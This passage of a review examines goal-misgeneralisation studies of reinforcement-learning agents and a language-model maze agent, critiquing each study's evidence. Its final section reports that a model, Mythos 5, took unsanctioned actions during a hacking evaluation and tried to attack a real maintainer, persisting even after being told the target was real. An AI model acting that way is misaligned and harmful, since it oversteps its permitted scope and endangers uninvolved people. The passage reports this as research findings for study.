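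Like the proposed retraining of the skin classifier, these experiments change the training data. They show that the same kind of network can learn to pursue the coin, and that the original agents ignored it because going right had always worked. But retraining produces a different network, so the experiments don't show which of the remaining cues the original agents used. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies the effects of training history on a larger scale, using mazes, more than 100 training sequences and 276 test environments.

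### The critic's estimate and the permeable wall

Langosco's network has two outputs, which can rely on different cues. One part, the actor, gives a probability for each possible action, and another, the critic, estimates the agent's future reward. The estimate discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a coin the agent is sure to reach in 100 steps counts for about 90% as much as one it reaches immediately. During training, the algorithm makes an action more likely if it leads to a better result than the critic estimated. After training, the critic no longer affects what the agent does.

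To find out which cues affected the critic, Langosco and colleagues compared its average estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The average estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage. The coin could still have raised the estimate in some images and lowered it in others, with the effects cancelling out in the average. But the higher estimate at the end of a level must have been mainly a response to something other than the coin.

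The researchers then separated the wall from the direction right by making the end wall permeable. An agent trying to reach the wall should stop there, or return after passing through. Instead, the agent kept moving right through the wall all 114 times it got there. If these cases were independent, the true rate of exceptions is probably below 3 percent.

In a typical run, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall, where the coin would have been in training, but the agent left that position. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to associate the wall with reward.

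### Why the actor and the critic can use different cues

On open ground, running right is the best action whether the coin is 20 steps away or 300, so the actor doesn't need information about the distance. The critic does, because a coin that the agent is sure to reach is worth 0.98 of its full value at 20 steps and 0.74 at 300. A tall wall is a good sign that the end of the level is near.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found a general difference of this kind in Procgen, a collection of games that includes CoinRun. In some of their networks the actor and the critic shared their early layers, and in others each had its own. With separate layers, the actor's activations contained 20 percent less information about which training level the agent was playing, while the critic's contained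 35 percent more. Information about which action the agent had taken between two successive images rose by 23 percent for the actor and fell by 48 percent for the critic.

In Langosco's agent, the actor and the critic shared their early layers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that the two may work better with different features in such a network. The shared activations could therefore encode the wall's position because the critic used it, even if the actor did not. A probe that found the wall's position in those activations could not show which output depended on it.

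A question about which feature "the network" relies on therefore needs to specify an output. To predict what the trained agent will do, a researcher needs to know which cues affect the actor. The critic matters if training continues, because its estimates help determine which actions become more likely. Langosco and colleagues add that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic estimated rewards correctly.

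### Coin detectors and attribution maps

In an earlier study, *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that a CoinRun network can detect coins. They trained the network on the original version of the game for about 2 billion steps. In the third of its five convolutional layers, a direction in the activations responded strongly to coins.

They also used attribution, which divides an output among the activations or parts of the image that produced it. Their method increases a layer's activations from zero to their actual values and adds up each one's contribution to the critic's estimate of success as they increase. In one image, the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and the estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single step.

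This seems to conflict with Langosco's finding that a visible coin made no difference to the critic. The networks and game versions were different, which may fully explain this. But the false coin was next to a wall, as real coins always were in training, so the critic may have been responding to the combination of coin and wall.

Hilton and colleagues themselves warn that attribution can be misleading when cues occur together, and give coins and long walls as an example. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. A network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same total at the end of every training level, but the second network would respond three times as strongly to a coin without a wall.

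Langosco and colleagues made simpler attribution maps, which show how much the critic's estimate would change if each pixel changed slightly. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They drew only a limited conclusion, because it was often unclear whether an object raised or lowered the estimate, and the coin might still have had some effect.

*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied attribution methods to five kinds of CoinRun agent, each trained on only 10 levels. Attribution maps from agents trained on so few levels may show little about how an agent handles coins in general. Hilton and colleagues trained networks on 100 levels, and these networks completed almost all of those levels but only 62 to 64 percent of new ones. Many of the features the researchers found in one network focused on irrelevant background objects.

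Hilton and colleagues also tested some of their features by editing the network. They removed the direction that responded to buzzsaws, one of the game's obstacles, using the same projection as in the simplest kind of erasure. The agent then failed 12.76 percent of levels because of buzzsaws, up from 0.37 percent, and its other abilities were unaffected. But making the buzzsaws invisible raised the share to 32.20 percent, so the edited network could still detect them some other way. They edited only the hazard detectors. Removing the coin detector would probably have changed little on ordinary levels, because the agent could still reach the coin by going right.

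Information about the coin may also disappear before the network chooses an action. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let an agent trained on ordinary levels hand control to an expert agent at any step. They trained a separate policy on levels with moved coins to decide when the agent should ask for help.

| What the help policy received | Help requested with the coin present | Help requested without the coin |
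|---|---|---|
| The image | 11.4% of the time | 0% of the time |
| The agent's second-to-last layer | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% of the time |

When the policy received only the agent's activations as input, it tended to ask for help near ledges, wherever the coin was. Trinh and colleagues infer that these activations did not represent the coin. A direct probe would be better evidence, because they had trained the policy to make good use of the expert, not to detect coins. Many coins were on ledges, so asking for help there worked well even without information about the coin. The inference is compatible with Hilton's coin detector, which was in a much earlier layer of a different network.

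### Hypotheses that remain open

The permeable wall rules out the idea that the actor goes to the wall and stays there, but at least five other descriptions of its behaviour remain possible.

| Description of the actor | What it would need | A test that could separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| It goes as far right as it can | A way to find routes to the right | A level where the way right begins with a detour to the left |
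| It moves right by default unless an obstacle requires something else | Recognition of nearby obstacles | The same detour |
| It heads for the wall when the wall is in view, and otherwise moves right | Recognition of the wall | An end wall in view to the agent's left |
| It keeps the scenery scrolling | Information about motion | A camera that doesn't follow the agent |
| It travels a certain distance | Memory or another measure of progress | Much longer levels |

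CoinRun's camera normally keeps the character in the centre, so the scenery slides left as the character runs right. An agent with memory could use this scrolling as a cue. The game has a setting that stops the scrolling, and *ARROW* (2026) used it to create one of a series of tasks for testing how agents learn. Langosco's agent had no memory and saw one still image at a time, so it could not have compared successive images or counted its steps. It could have responded to motion only if the image showed the agent's speed, as in the version that Hilton and colleagues used. Scrolling and distance are more plausible cues for the agents that Shah and colleagues trained, which had memory.

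The wall is harder to rule out. It comes into view only near the end of a level, so it can't explain why the agent goes right before then. Once the wall is visible, heading for it and moving right require much the same actions until the agent reaches it. In training, the level ended there because the agent collected the coin. An agent passing through the wall is therefore in a situation it never met in training, and its behavior there may not show what guided it on the way. Trinh and colleagues found that their agent's choice of action was most uncertain at the far right wall and rarely uncertain near a misplaced coin.

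The first two descriptions predict the same behaviour whenever the path to the right is open. They differ when the agent has to go left first, for example to reach a ladder or a higher platform that leads over a barrier. An agent that moves right by default would keep running into the barrier, while an agent that can plan a route to the right would turn back and take the route over it.

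## Maze agents and the cheese, the corner or the colour

The CoinRun agent seems to have learned to follow a direction instead of an object. Langosco and colleagues found the same problem in agents trained to solve mazes, which seemed to follow a place or a colour. In their first maze experiment, the agent is a mouse that starts at the bottom left, sees an image of the whole maze and earns a reward only by reaching a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the researchers moved it to a random square, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

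They then trained agents with the cheese at a random square within a region around that corner. The larger the region, the more often the agents found cheese elsewhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because an agent that only goes to the corner will miss some of the cheese in training. But heading for the corner is right for most of the journey, so an agent that starts that way needs to look for the cheese only near the end.

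### A yellow gem or a red line

In the second experiment, the target was a yellow diagonal line at a random place in the maze, so only its appearance identified it. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 runs, leaving out runs in which it had to pass through the red line to get there.

This is a cue-conflict test, like the picture of a cat with elephant skin. In training, a yellow colour and a line shape both predicted the reward. In the test, one object has the colour and the other has the shape. The agent's route shows which cue influences it more, though the other cue may still have some influence, as in the two-cue policy.

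As with the stylised images, one cue was harder to see than the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the agent receives a shrunken copy of the image, in which the line disappears about half the time and the gem about 20 percent of the time. They therefore consider the original result relatively weak.

A rough calculation still suggests that the preference for colour was real. It assumes that the two objects disappear independently, and that the agent goes to the visible object if it sees only one and chooses at random if it sees neither. An agent with no preference would then reach the gem first in 65 percent of runs, an agent that always preferred the line's shape in 45 percent, and an agent that always preferred the gem's colour in 85 percent. The observed 89 percent fits only the last. But both objects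 would be visible in only about 40 percent of runs, so the test provides much less evidence than its 102 runs suggest.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the experiment in small mazes where both objects were always visible. They trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, and most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line.

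They explain this by saying that the agents don't detect yellow as a single colour. An image reaches the network as separate red, green and blue values, and yellow is high in both red and green. An agent that learned to find the target by its green values would recognise a green line but could miss a red one, and the reverse holds for an agent that used the red values. Either method works perfectly in training. On plain black backgrounds, the agents split about evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one, and this preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line.

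So "colour" may be the wrong name for the winning cue in the original test. The agent may have learned to reach a line with high green values, and gone to the gem because the red line had none. But this account is incomplete. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, where the target was visible only in the red values. They then split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, both fully visible in red. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain this result.

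Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents' choices more than colour did, which shows that maze agents do not prefer colour in general. Their agents saw sharper images and trained on different objects, so a preference found in one set of mazes may not hold in another.

### Predicting where the mouse will go

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the inside of one of Langosco's cheese-seeking agents, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. Agents trained with a region of one square or 2 by 2 squares never pursued cheese outside the corner region, but the 5 by 5 agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. In a few mazes it reached neither.

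To find out what determined whether the agent went to the cheese or the corner, the researchers ran it once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point, which they called the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4 percent of the time, making nearly two-fifths fewer errors than always guessing "cheese".

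| Distances the model used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess cheese) | 71.4% |
| Cheese to corner, in a straight line | 77.3% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps and in a straight line | 75.9% |
| Cheese to corner, and decision square to cheese in steps | 81.7% |
| All three | 82.4% |

The agent was less likely to go to the cheese when any of these distances was larger. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), an earlier write-up of the project, describes two mazes that show how much the cheese's distance from the corner matters. In one, the mouse makes a detour of four squares to get the cheese. In the other, the cheese is farther from the corner and the mouse doesn't make a detour of even two squares.

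Mini and colleagues emphasise the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese. Because the agent can't walk through walls, how quickly it can reach the cheese depends on the number of steps. If straight-line distance also affects its behaviour, the agent is responding partly to how close the cheese looks. But the evidence for this is thin. Step distance and straight-line distance to the cheese have a correlation of 0.89, and adding straight-line distance to the model improves its accuracy by less than a percentage point. They report that the effect of straight-line distance kept the same direction in repeated checks, but its published coefficient is 0.523 in a model with six distances and −0.516 in the model with three. The coefficient was zero for three of the 12 other agents they analysed this way.

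Predictions based on the distance from the decision square to the corner were no more accurate than always guessing the same outcome. The distance could still influence the agent, because accuracy can miss even a large effect. If a factor lowered the chance of going to the cheese from 80 to 60 percent, "cheese" would remain the better guess, so the predictions would not change.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

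The activations about halfway through the network form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that works as a coarse map of the image. Mini and colleagues looked at these maps while moving the cheese around the maze, and found 11 channels whose high values moved with it.

To test whether the network used the information in the 11 channels, the researchers replaced the activations of all 11 with those from a different maze. If the channels affect behaviour only through the cheese's location, the replacement should not change behaviour when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour through the cheese's location and also through something else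 that the researchers did not identify.

A second control used 11 other channels chosen at random. The table shows the average change in the agent's action probabilities across all open squares of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location changed. The changes are small partly because most squares in a maze offer no real choice of route.

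The researchers could also redirect the agent by editing a single activation out of 32,768. They set one value in channel 55 to 5.5, at the position corresponding to a chosen square of the maze, and the agent often went to that square and ignored the real cheese. This worked less often for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, just as the agent often ignored real cheese far from the corner.

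They measured the effect as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the way to the target square, which makes scores comparable between long and short routes. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. This difference compounds with each step. If every step of a ten-step route had a probability of 0.65, the agent would complete it without a wrong turn about 1 percent of the time, compared with nearly 3 percent at 0.70.

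Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that they didn't find. They may be right, but the edits were also crude imitations of cheese. Each edit changed one number per channel, whereas real cheese changes a patch of neighbouring values in a pattern that later layers have learned to use. The edits would therefore be less effective than real cheese even if the 11 channels were the only ones that mattered. A fairer comparison would copy all 11 channels from a maze with cheese on the target square and score the result in the same way.

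### Whether the channels are redundant

Mini and colleagues call the network's goal representations redundant because many channels track the same cheese. This means the channels carry the same information. To show that they can also replace one another, as GPT-2's backup heads partly do, researchers would have to remove them one at a time and then together.

One result in the earlier write-up is close to half of such a test. When Turner and colleagues replaced only channel 55, the average change in action probabilities was 0.18 percent with the cheese in the same place and 0.31 percent with it elsewhere. The difference, 0.13 points, is about a third of the 0.38 points for all 11 channels. If the two measurements are comparable, channel 55 accounts for much more than an eleventh of the effect, so the channels are not interchangeable copies. Each channel may add something to the decision,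 in which case there is little redundancy in the causal sense.

It is also doubtful that they represent a goal. The researchers computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the activations as the agent moved through the maze made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it made no difference.

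That is what we would expect if the vector carries the cheese's location to later layers, since subtracting it removes that information and adding it only repeats it. In several mazes, the agent with the vector subtracted behaved just like an agent in a maze without cheese, though in a few others the match was imperfect. The vector also worked in another maze if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze. If the vector represented how much the agent wanted cheese, its effect should not have depended on the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues think subtracting the vector probably removes the agent's ability to see cheese at one location.

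A reader of the earlier write-up raised the same objection about channel 55, suggesting that it might encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. One reply was that a motivation has to be made of simpler parts, and that a signal attracting the agent to wherever the cheese appears to be is one of them. In that sense, the channels are part of a cheese-seeking mechanism, but they don't show that the mechanism is a separate goal competing with another elsewhere in the network.

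### Several goals or one rule

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the context determines which one. Their main behavioural evidence is that features of the maze predict which destination the agent chooses. This rules out an agent that picks a destination at random or has a single fixed destination, but not one that follows a single rule that takes distances into account.

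In fact, their statistical model is such a rule. It predicts the agent's choice from a single weighted sum:

log-odds of cheese = 1.355 − 1.405x − 0.577y − 0.516z

Here x is the distance from the cheese to the corner, y is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and z is the straight-line distance between the same two squares. The distances must be in rescaled units, because in whole squares the formula would almost never predict cheese. The model predicts "cheese" when the sum is positive. The model has the same form as the two-cue policy in the corridor, with distances in place of directions, and it contains no switch between goals.

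The two readings would lead to different predictions if the goals were strictly separate. Suppose a researcher strengthens the network's response to the corner by a fixed amount. If the network uses a single weighted sum, the log-odds of going to the cheese should fall by the same amount everywhere, for example from 2 to 1 when the cheese is near and from 0 to −1 when it is far. The chance of going to the cheese would then drop from 88 to 73 percent when it is near and from 50 to 27 percent when it is far. If nearby cheese instead switched the agent to a cheese goal and turned the corner goal off, strengthening the response to the corner should make no difference when the cheese is near.

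Mini and colleagues had a tool for this experiment, a "top-right vector", which they computed by comparing a maze with a version of it that had an open path to the extreme top-right square. Adding the vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner. But they reported its effect over 100 mazes without separating those where the cheese was near from those where it was far.

The researchers also found that adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once. This shows that the two signals can be changed separately, but that is consistent with either a weighted sum or a switch, since a weighted sum also has separate terms. Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the agent less likely to go to the corner, although a simple sum of the signals would predict that it should. This need not indicate a switch, because later layers could respond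 to an increase in the signal and not to a decrease.

The 17.6 percent of choices that the model got wrong don't help to decide the matter, because they could have several causes. Some may reflect a switch that a weighted sum can't describe. Others may come from features of the mazes that the study did not measure, or from chance, because the agent samples its actions from probabilities. Running the agent many times in the same maze would show how accurately any model could predict its choices.

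The data don't separate the two readings, and the readings may not conflict. "Several context-dependent goals" can also mean that the pull of each destination varies gradually with distance and the stronger pull wins, which amounts to a weighted sum. The one-rule description has the advantage of specifying how context matters, and it makes numerical predictions that could turn out to be wrong. It also fits the agent's training, in which heading for the top right and then taking the nearby cheese was always a good policy.

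Brown and Young found some evidence that other agents follow a single rule. They had 108 maze agents choose between the objects in every pair drawn from a set of 24, with 100 runs for each pair, and tried to summarise each agent's choices with one score per object. In this model, the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. If A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose A over B 73 percent of the time, B over C 73 percent of the time and A over C 88 percent of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs.

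An agent whose goal changed with every pair of objects would be less consistent. But the scores average over mazes in which each object is sometimes near and sometimes far, so they couldn't reveal the goal Mini and colleagues propose, which switches with distance.

### Plans in Sokoban networks

The maze experiments found where the network represents the cheese but not where it represents its choice. Researchers have come closer to finding a representation of the choice in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so a wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

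Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network with memory that performs several rounds of computation before each move. They trained separate linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all, and the direction from which the agent would next enter it. Probes on the network's activations did far better than probes on the board, so the network had computed much of this information about its future moves.

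To test whether the agent used it, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the probes' direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the direction for the first step of the long route to the activations for the square where that route began. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares the probes' directions with random directions of similar size.

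| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes' directions clearly affect the agent's choice of route. The random controls are less reassuring than their averages suggest, because most varied widely. For the agent's route in layer 3, the standard deviation across five sets of random directions was 38 points, so at least one set must have worked most of the time. In some levels, making the short route look unusual in any way may easily disrupt the agent's choice.

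Adding a signal shows that it can change the route, but not that the agent needs it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025) tested whether a network of the same design needs such signals by removing them. They inspected all 96 of its channels and classified 59 as path channels, which are active on squares where a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction. At each step, they erased what a channel had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute its value from the current image. This removes a long-term plan while keeping the activations closer to normal than setting them to zero would.

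Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while erasing that of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. The gap is not just due to the larger number of path channels, because erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3 percent. The network therefore depends on the path channels to carry plans forward.

The same network shows more clearly than the maze agent that reliance on a feature can depend on context. Taufeeque and colleagues edited channels to make the agent take a different action, and succeeded 86.3 percent of the time with the channels for box movements but only 53.2 percent with those for the agent's own movements. They explain that the second group matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Because they specify the context in advance, anyone could check this explanation by counting only the moves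 without a box, but the published figure includes both kinds of move.

They also found that competing routes inhibit each other, and that the more strongly active one survives. If the maze network works similarly, both descriptions of it would be partly right. The cheese and the corner would start with graded strengths, as in a weighted sum, and competition would then leave a single destination, as in a switch between goals. Looking for this competition in the layers after the cheese-tracking channels would test the idea more directly than fitting distances to the mouse's choices.

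## Useless keys and other irrelevant cues in agents

The maze corner and CoinRun's end wall coincided with the reward in training but did not cause it. An agent can also learn to pursue something that helps it earn the reward, and keep pursuing it where it no longer helps.

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with a game called Keys and Chests, which Matthew Barnett had suggested in 2019. The agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it reaches. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and uses up the key. Only opening chests earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, while the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of a level trying to reach the keys it already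 had, which the game displays in the top-right corner of the screen.

### A useful step as a proxy

With k keys and c chests, an agent can open at most min(k, c) chests. One more key raises this limit by one if k is less than c, and otherwise makes no difference. Every key in the training levels therefore allowed the agent to open another chest, while half of the keys in the test levels were useless.

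An agent pursuing the coin in CoinRun doesn't need to respond to the wall, so it is a flaw if its route depends on the wall. But an agent pursuing chests needs keys to open them. Removing a key from the maze would change its route, but it would also change the route of an agent that collects keys for their own sake, so a simple test of reliance can't distinguish the two. Only the second agent keeps seeking keys once it has enough for the remaining chests. To tell which kind of agent it has, a researcher has to vary both the keys and the chests and check whether the effect of one depends on the other.

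A goal of collecting keys also explains less of the keys agent's behaviour in training than a goal of reaching the corner explains of the mouse's. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets all the cheese in training, but an agent interested only in keys would open chests only by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore describe their agent as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". This worked well in training because chests were so common that finding keys was the hard part. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about having descendants.

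The agent's average reward was much lower in the test than in training. Surplus keys may not explain the whole drop, because scarce chests take longer to find than plentiful ones. A better comparison is with agents trained on levels like those in the test. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, using their own version of the game. One kind of level had 3 keys and 10 chests and the other had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent could open at most three chests in either. With standard training, agents did poorly on the levels with surplus keys unless such levels made up about 10 percent of their training.

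Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that a small share of such levels may not be enough. Suppose the reward on each level is between 0 and 1, and that pursuing the proxy loses no reward on 99 percent of the training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy then loses at most 0.01 reward on average, so training that stops slightly short of the best possible score may never correct it. The proof also applies to proxies that merely coincide with the reward. In the same experiments, the threshold was also about 10 percent for a mouse whose cheese was usually in the corner, so there is no sign that proxies that are useful steps toward the reward are harder to train away than coincidental ones.

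### A key that opens nothing

Agents trained by reward have to work out the goal from experience, but a language model can be told what it is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, mazes drawn in text with one symbol per square. They prompted the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it chose one move at a time after writing out some reasoning.

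The researchers first checked whether the layout mattered by reflecting, rotating and transposing the mazes and by swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance. This doesn't rule out a preference for one direction, like the CoinRun agent's preference for the right, because in randomly generated mazes such a preference would help about as often as it hurt, both before and after a reflection, so average performance would hardly change.

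They then added a key. In some mazes the model needed it to open a locked door, and in others there was no door, so the key was useless. A third kind of maze had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them.

| Maze | Picked up the key | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Locked door | 100% | 100% |
| No door | 17.0% | 98.9% |
| Two paths, key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| Same two paths, no key | – | 75.5% |

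The first two rows vary whether the key is useful, which a test of the Keys and Chests agent should also do. The model picked up every key it needed and left most of the useless ones alone, so its response to the key clearly depended on the door. But it still took the useless key in about one run in six, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves in these mazes were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conclude that objects that look like goals influence the model even when they have no function.

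### How often the model would have gone there anyway

Each of these figures needs a baseline, like the invisible coin in CoinRun. The obvious baseline for the mazes with two paths is 50 percent. If the model had chosen between the paths at random, the chance of it picking up the key in 67 percent of runs would have been less than one in a thousand. But the model may take certain paths more often for other reasons, such as a habit of moving sideways before moving down. The best baseline is therefore how often the model crossed the key's square in the same mazes with the key removed. Arghal and colleagues ran those mazes but did not report that share. If it was 50 percent, the key attracted the model in an additional 17 percent of runs, and if it was 65 percent, the key made almost no difference.

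They also point out that runs with and without the key took different routes. On average, only 66 percent of the squares visited in either run of a pair were visited in both. However, two runs in the same maze can differ by chance when there are two equally good paths. If the model chose between them at random, the two runs would take different paths in half of the pairs. If those pairs shared 30 percent of their squares and the other pairs shared all of them, the average would be 65 percent even if the key had no effect.

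The lower success rate with the key is weak evidence too. The percentages match 70 successes with the key and 74 without it, out of 98 pairs. Even if the key caused four failures and prevented none, which is the most favourable case for an effect, a difference this large would arise by chance one time in eight. The model also chose optimal moves slightly more often with the key than without it (76.0 against 74.3 percent).

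The right baseline for the 75 percent of non-optimal moves that led towards a key depends on where the key was. If the goal is above and to the right of the agent, with no walls nearby, the non-optimal moves are down and left. Both lead towards a key at the lower left, only one leads towards a key at the upper left, and neither leads towards a key at the upper right. A fair test would count how often the model moves towards an empty square in the same position. Since only about 3 percent of moves were non-optimal, a few detours could also account for most of the 75 percent.

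### Whether the prompt explains the pull

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt could also explain the behavior. It says that keys can unlock doors, includes an example maze with both, and states, under the word "Important", that "you must pick up the key before you can open the door". At each step it also reports whether the agent is carrying a key. The prompt recommends fetching the key only if a door is in the way, so a careful reader would ignore a key in a maze without a door. But a model that follows instructions imperfectly might fetch it anyway because keys are so prominent in the prompt.

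The key was also the only symbol in these mazes with no function, and an unusual symbol might attract the model regardless of what it was called. Changing the prompt could distinguish the three explanations.

| Change to the prompt | Pull if games are the cause | Pull if the instructions are the cause | Pull if any unusual symbol attracts the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the name "key", remove the rules about doors | Yes | No | Yes |
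| Rename the key "token", keep the rules | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rename it and remove the rules | No | No | Yes |

Until someone runs these versions, the model's tendency to go for the key is not good evidence of a goal learned in training, because the model may instead be misapplying an instruction.

### Maps and plans in the activations

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model's activations encoded the maze layout just before and just after it wrote its reasoning. They trained probes to predict from the activations and a square's coordinates whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. On mazes of 11 by 11 squares, a linear probe was right only 39 percent of the time, but a nonlinear probe with a hidden layer reached 76 percent. The nonlinear probe often marked several neighbouring squares as the agent or the goal, although its best guess for each was less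 than two squares off on average. It was worse at locating walls.

After the reasoning, the map's accuracy fell from about 75 to 60 percent, while accuracy in decoding the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 percent, where guessing gives 25. The activations from before the reasoning were better for predicting sequences of five or more moves, though even with those the probe got the first five moves right only 7.3 percent of the time. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from representing the surroundings to choosing the next action. The later activations may contain more about the next move than the probe found, because the model has usually chosen a move in its written reasoning by then.

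On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal on the decoded map, so the model might have chosen them because it represented the maze incorrectly. But 61 to 87 percent of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right in the real maze, depending on the maze's size. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze better than the decoded map (87 against 83 percent). The probe must therefore have introduced at least some of the map's errors.

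Arghal and colleagues attribute the worse fit to the blurring, and show that the fit improves when they allow several possible positions for the agent and the goal. This improvement is hard to interpret without a control, because allowing more positions makes more moves count as optimal. A control that allowed the same number of random positions near the true ones would show how much of the improvement comes from the probe.

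All of this evidence concerns how well the decoded maps agree with the agent's actions. The researchers intervened on the activations, but not on the map itself. They ran pairs of small mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and therefore in the best action, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the action in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once changed it, but only at the symbols of the maze or at the last position before the answer.

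Patching every layer at the maze symbols is nearly the same as giving the model a different maze, and patching every layer just before the answer replaces almost everything that determines the answer. Neither result shows that the model uses the information the probes found. The patches that failed to change the answer don't show that the model ignores this information, since it could have recovered the original answer from unpatched layers or from its written reasoning. The Sokoban experiments went further, because the researchers changed the agent's route by adding the probes' own directions. No patch in the maze study involved the key, and no probe was trained to detect it, so the study can't show how the key affected the model internally.

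### When the target is a real person

The useless key may have influenced a model when it should not have. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, found the opposite problem, where a model's behaviour did not depend on a fact that should have mattered.

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking ability of Mythos 5, a language model from Anthropic. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model tried to attack a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise, though no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that internet access was on, the usual safeguards were off, and the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model had described the people it was targeting as part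 of the exercise. If it attacked because it believed this, evidence that they were real should have stopped it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet, then let the model continue. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the rules allowed it.

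After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and against the rules. But the clarifications did not lower the attack rate. With all 16, the model prepared or attempted an attack in all 25 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate at which the clarifications would stop it is probably below 11 percent.

Asking the model a question works somewhat like a probe, because it shows that the model can extract the fact from the summary. The replay shows that the attack didn't depend on that fact. When the researchers added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued the attack in only 3 of 25 runs. So it didn't ignore all additions to its summary, although this section was more prominent than the individual clarifications.

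### Other explanations for the gap

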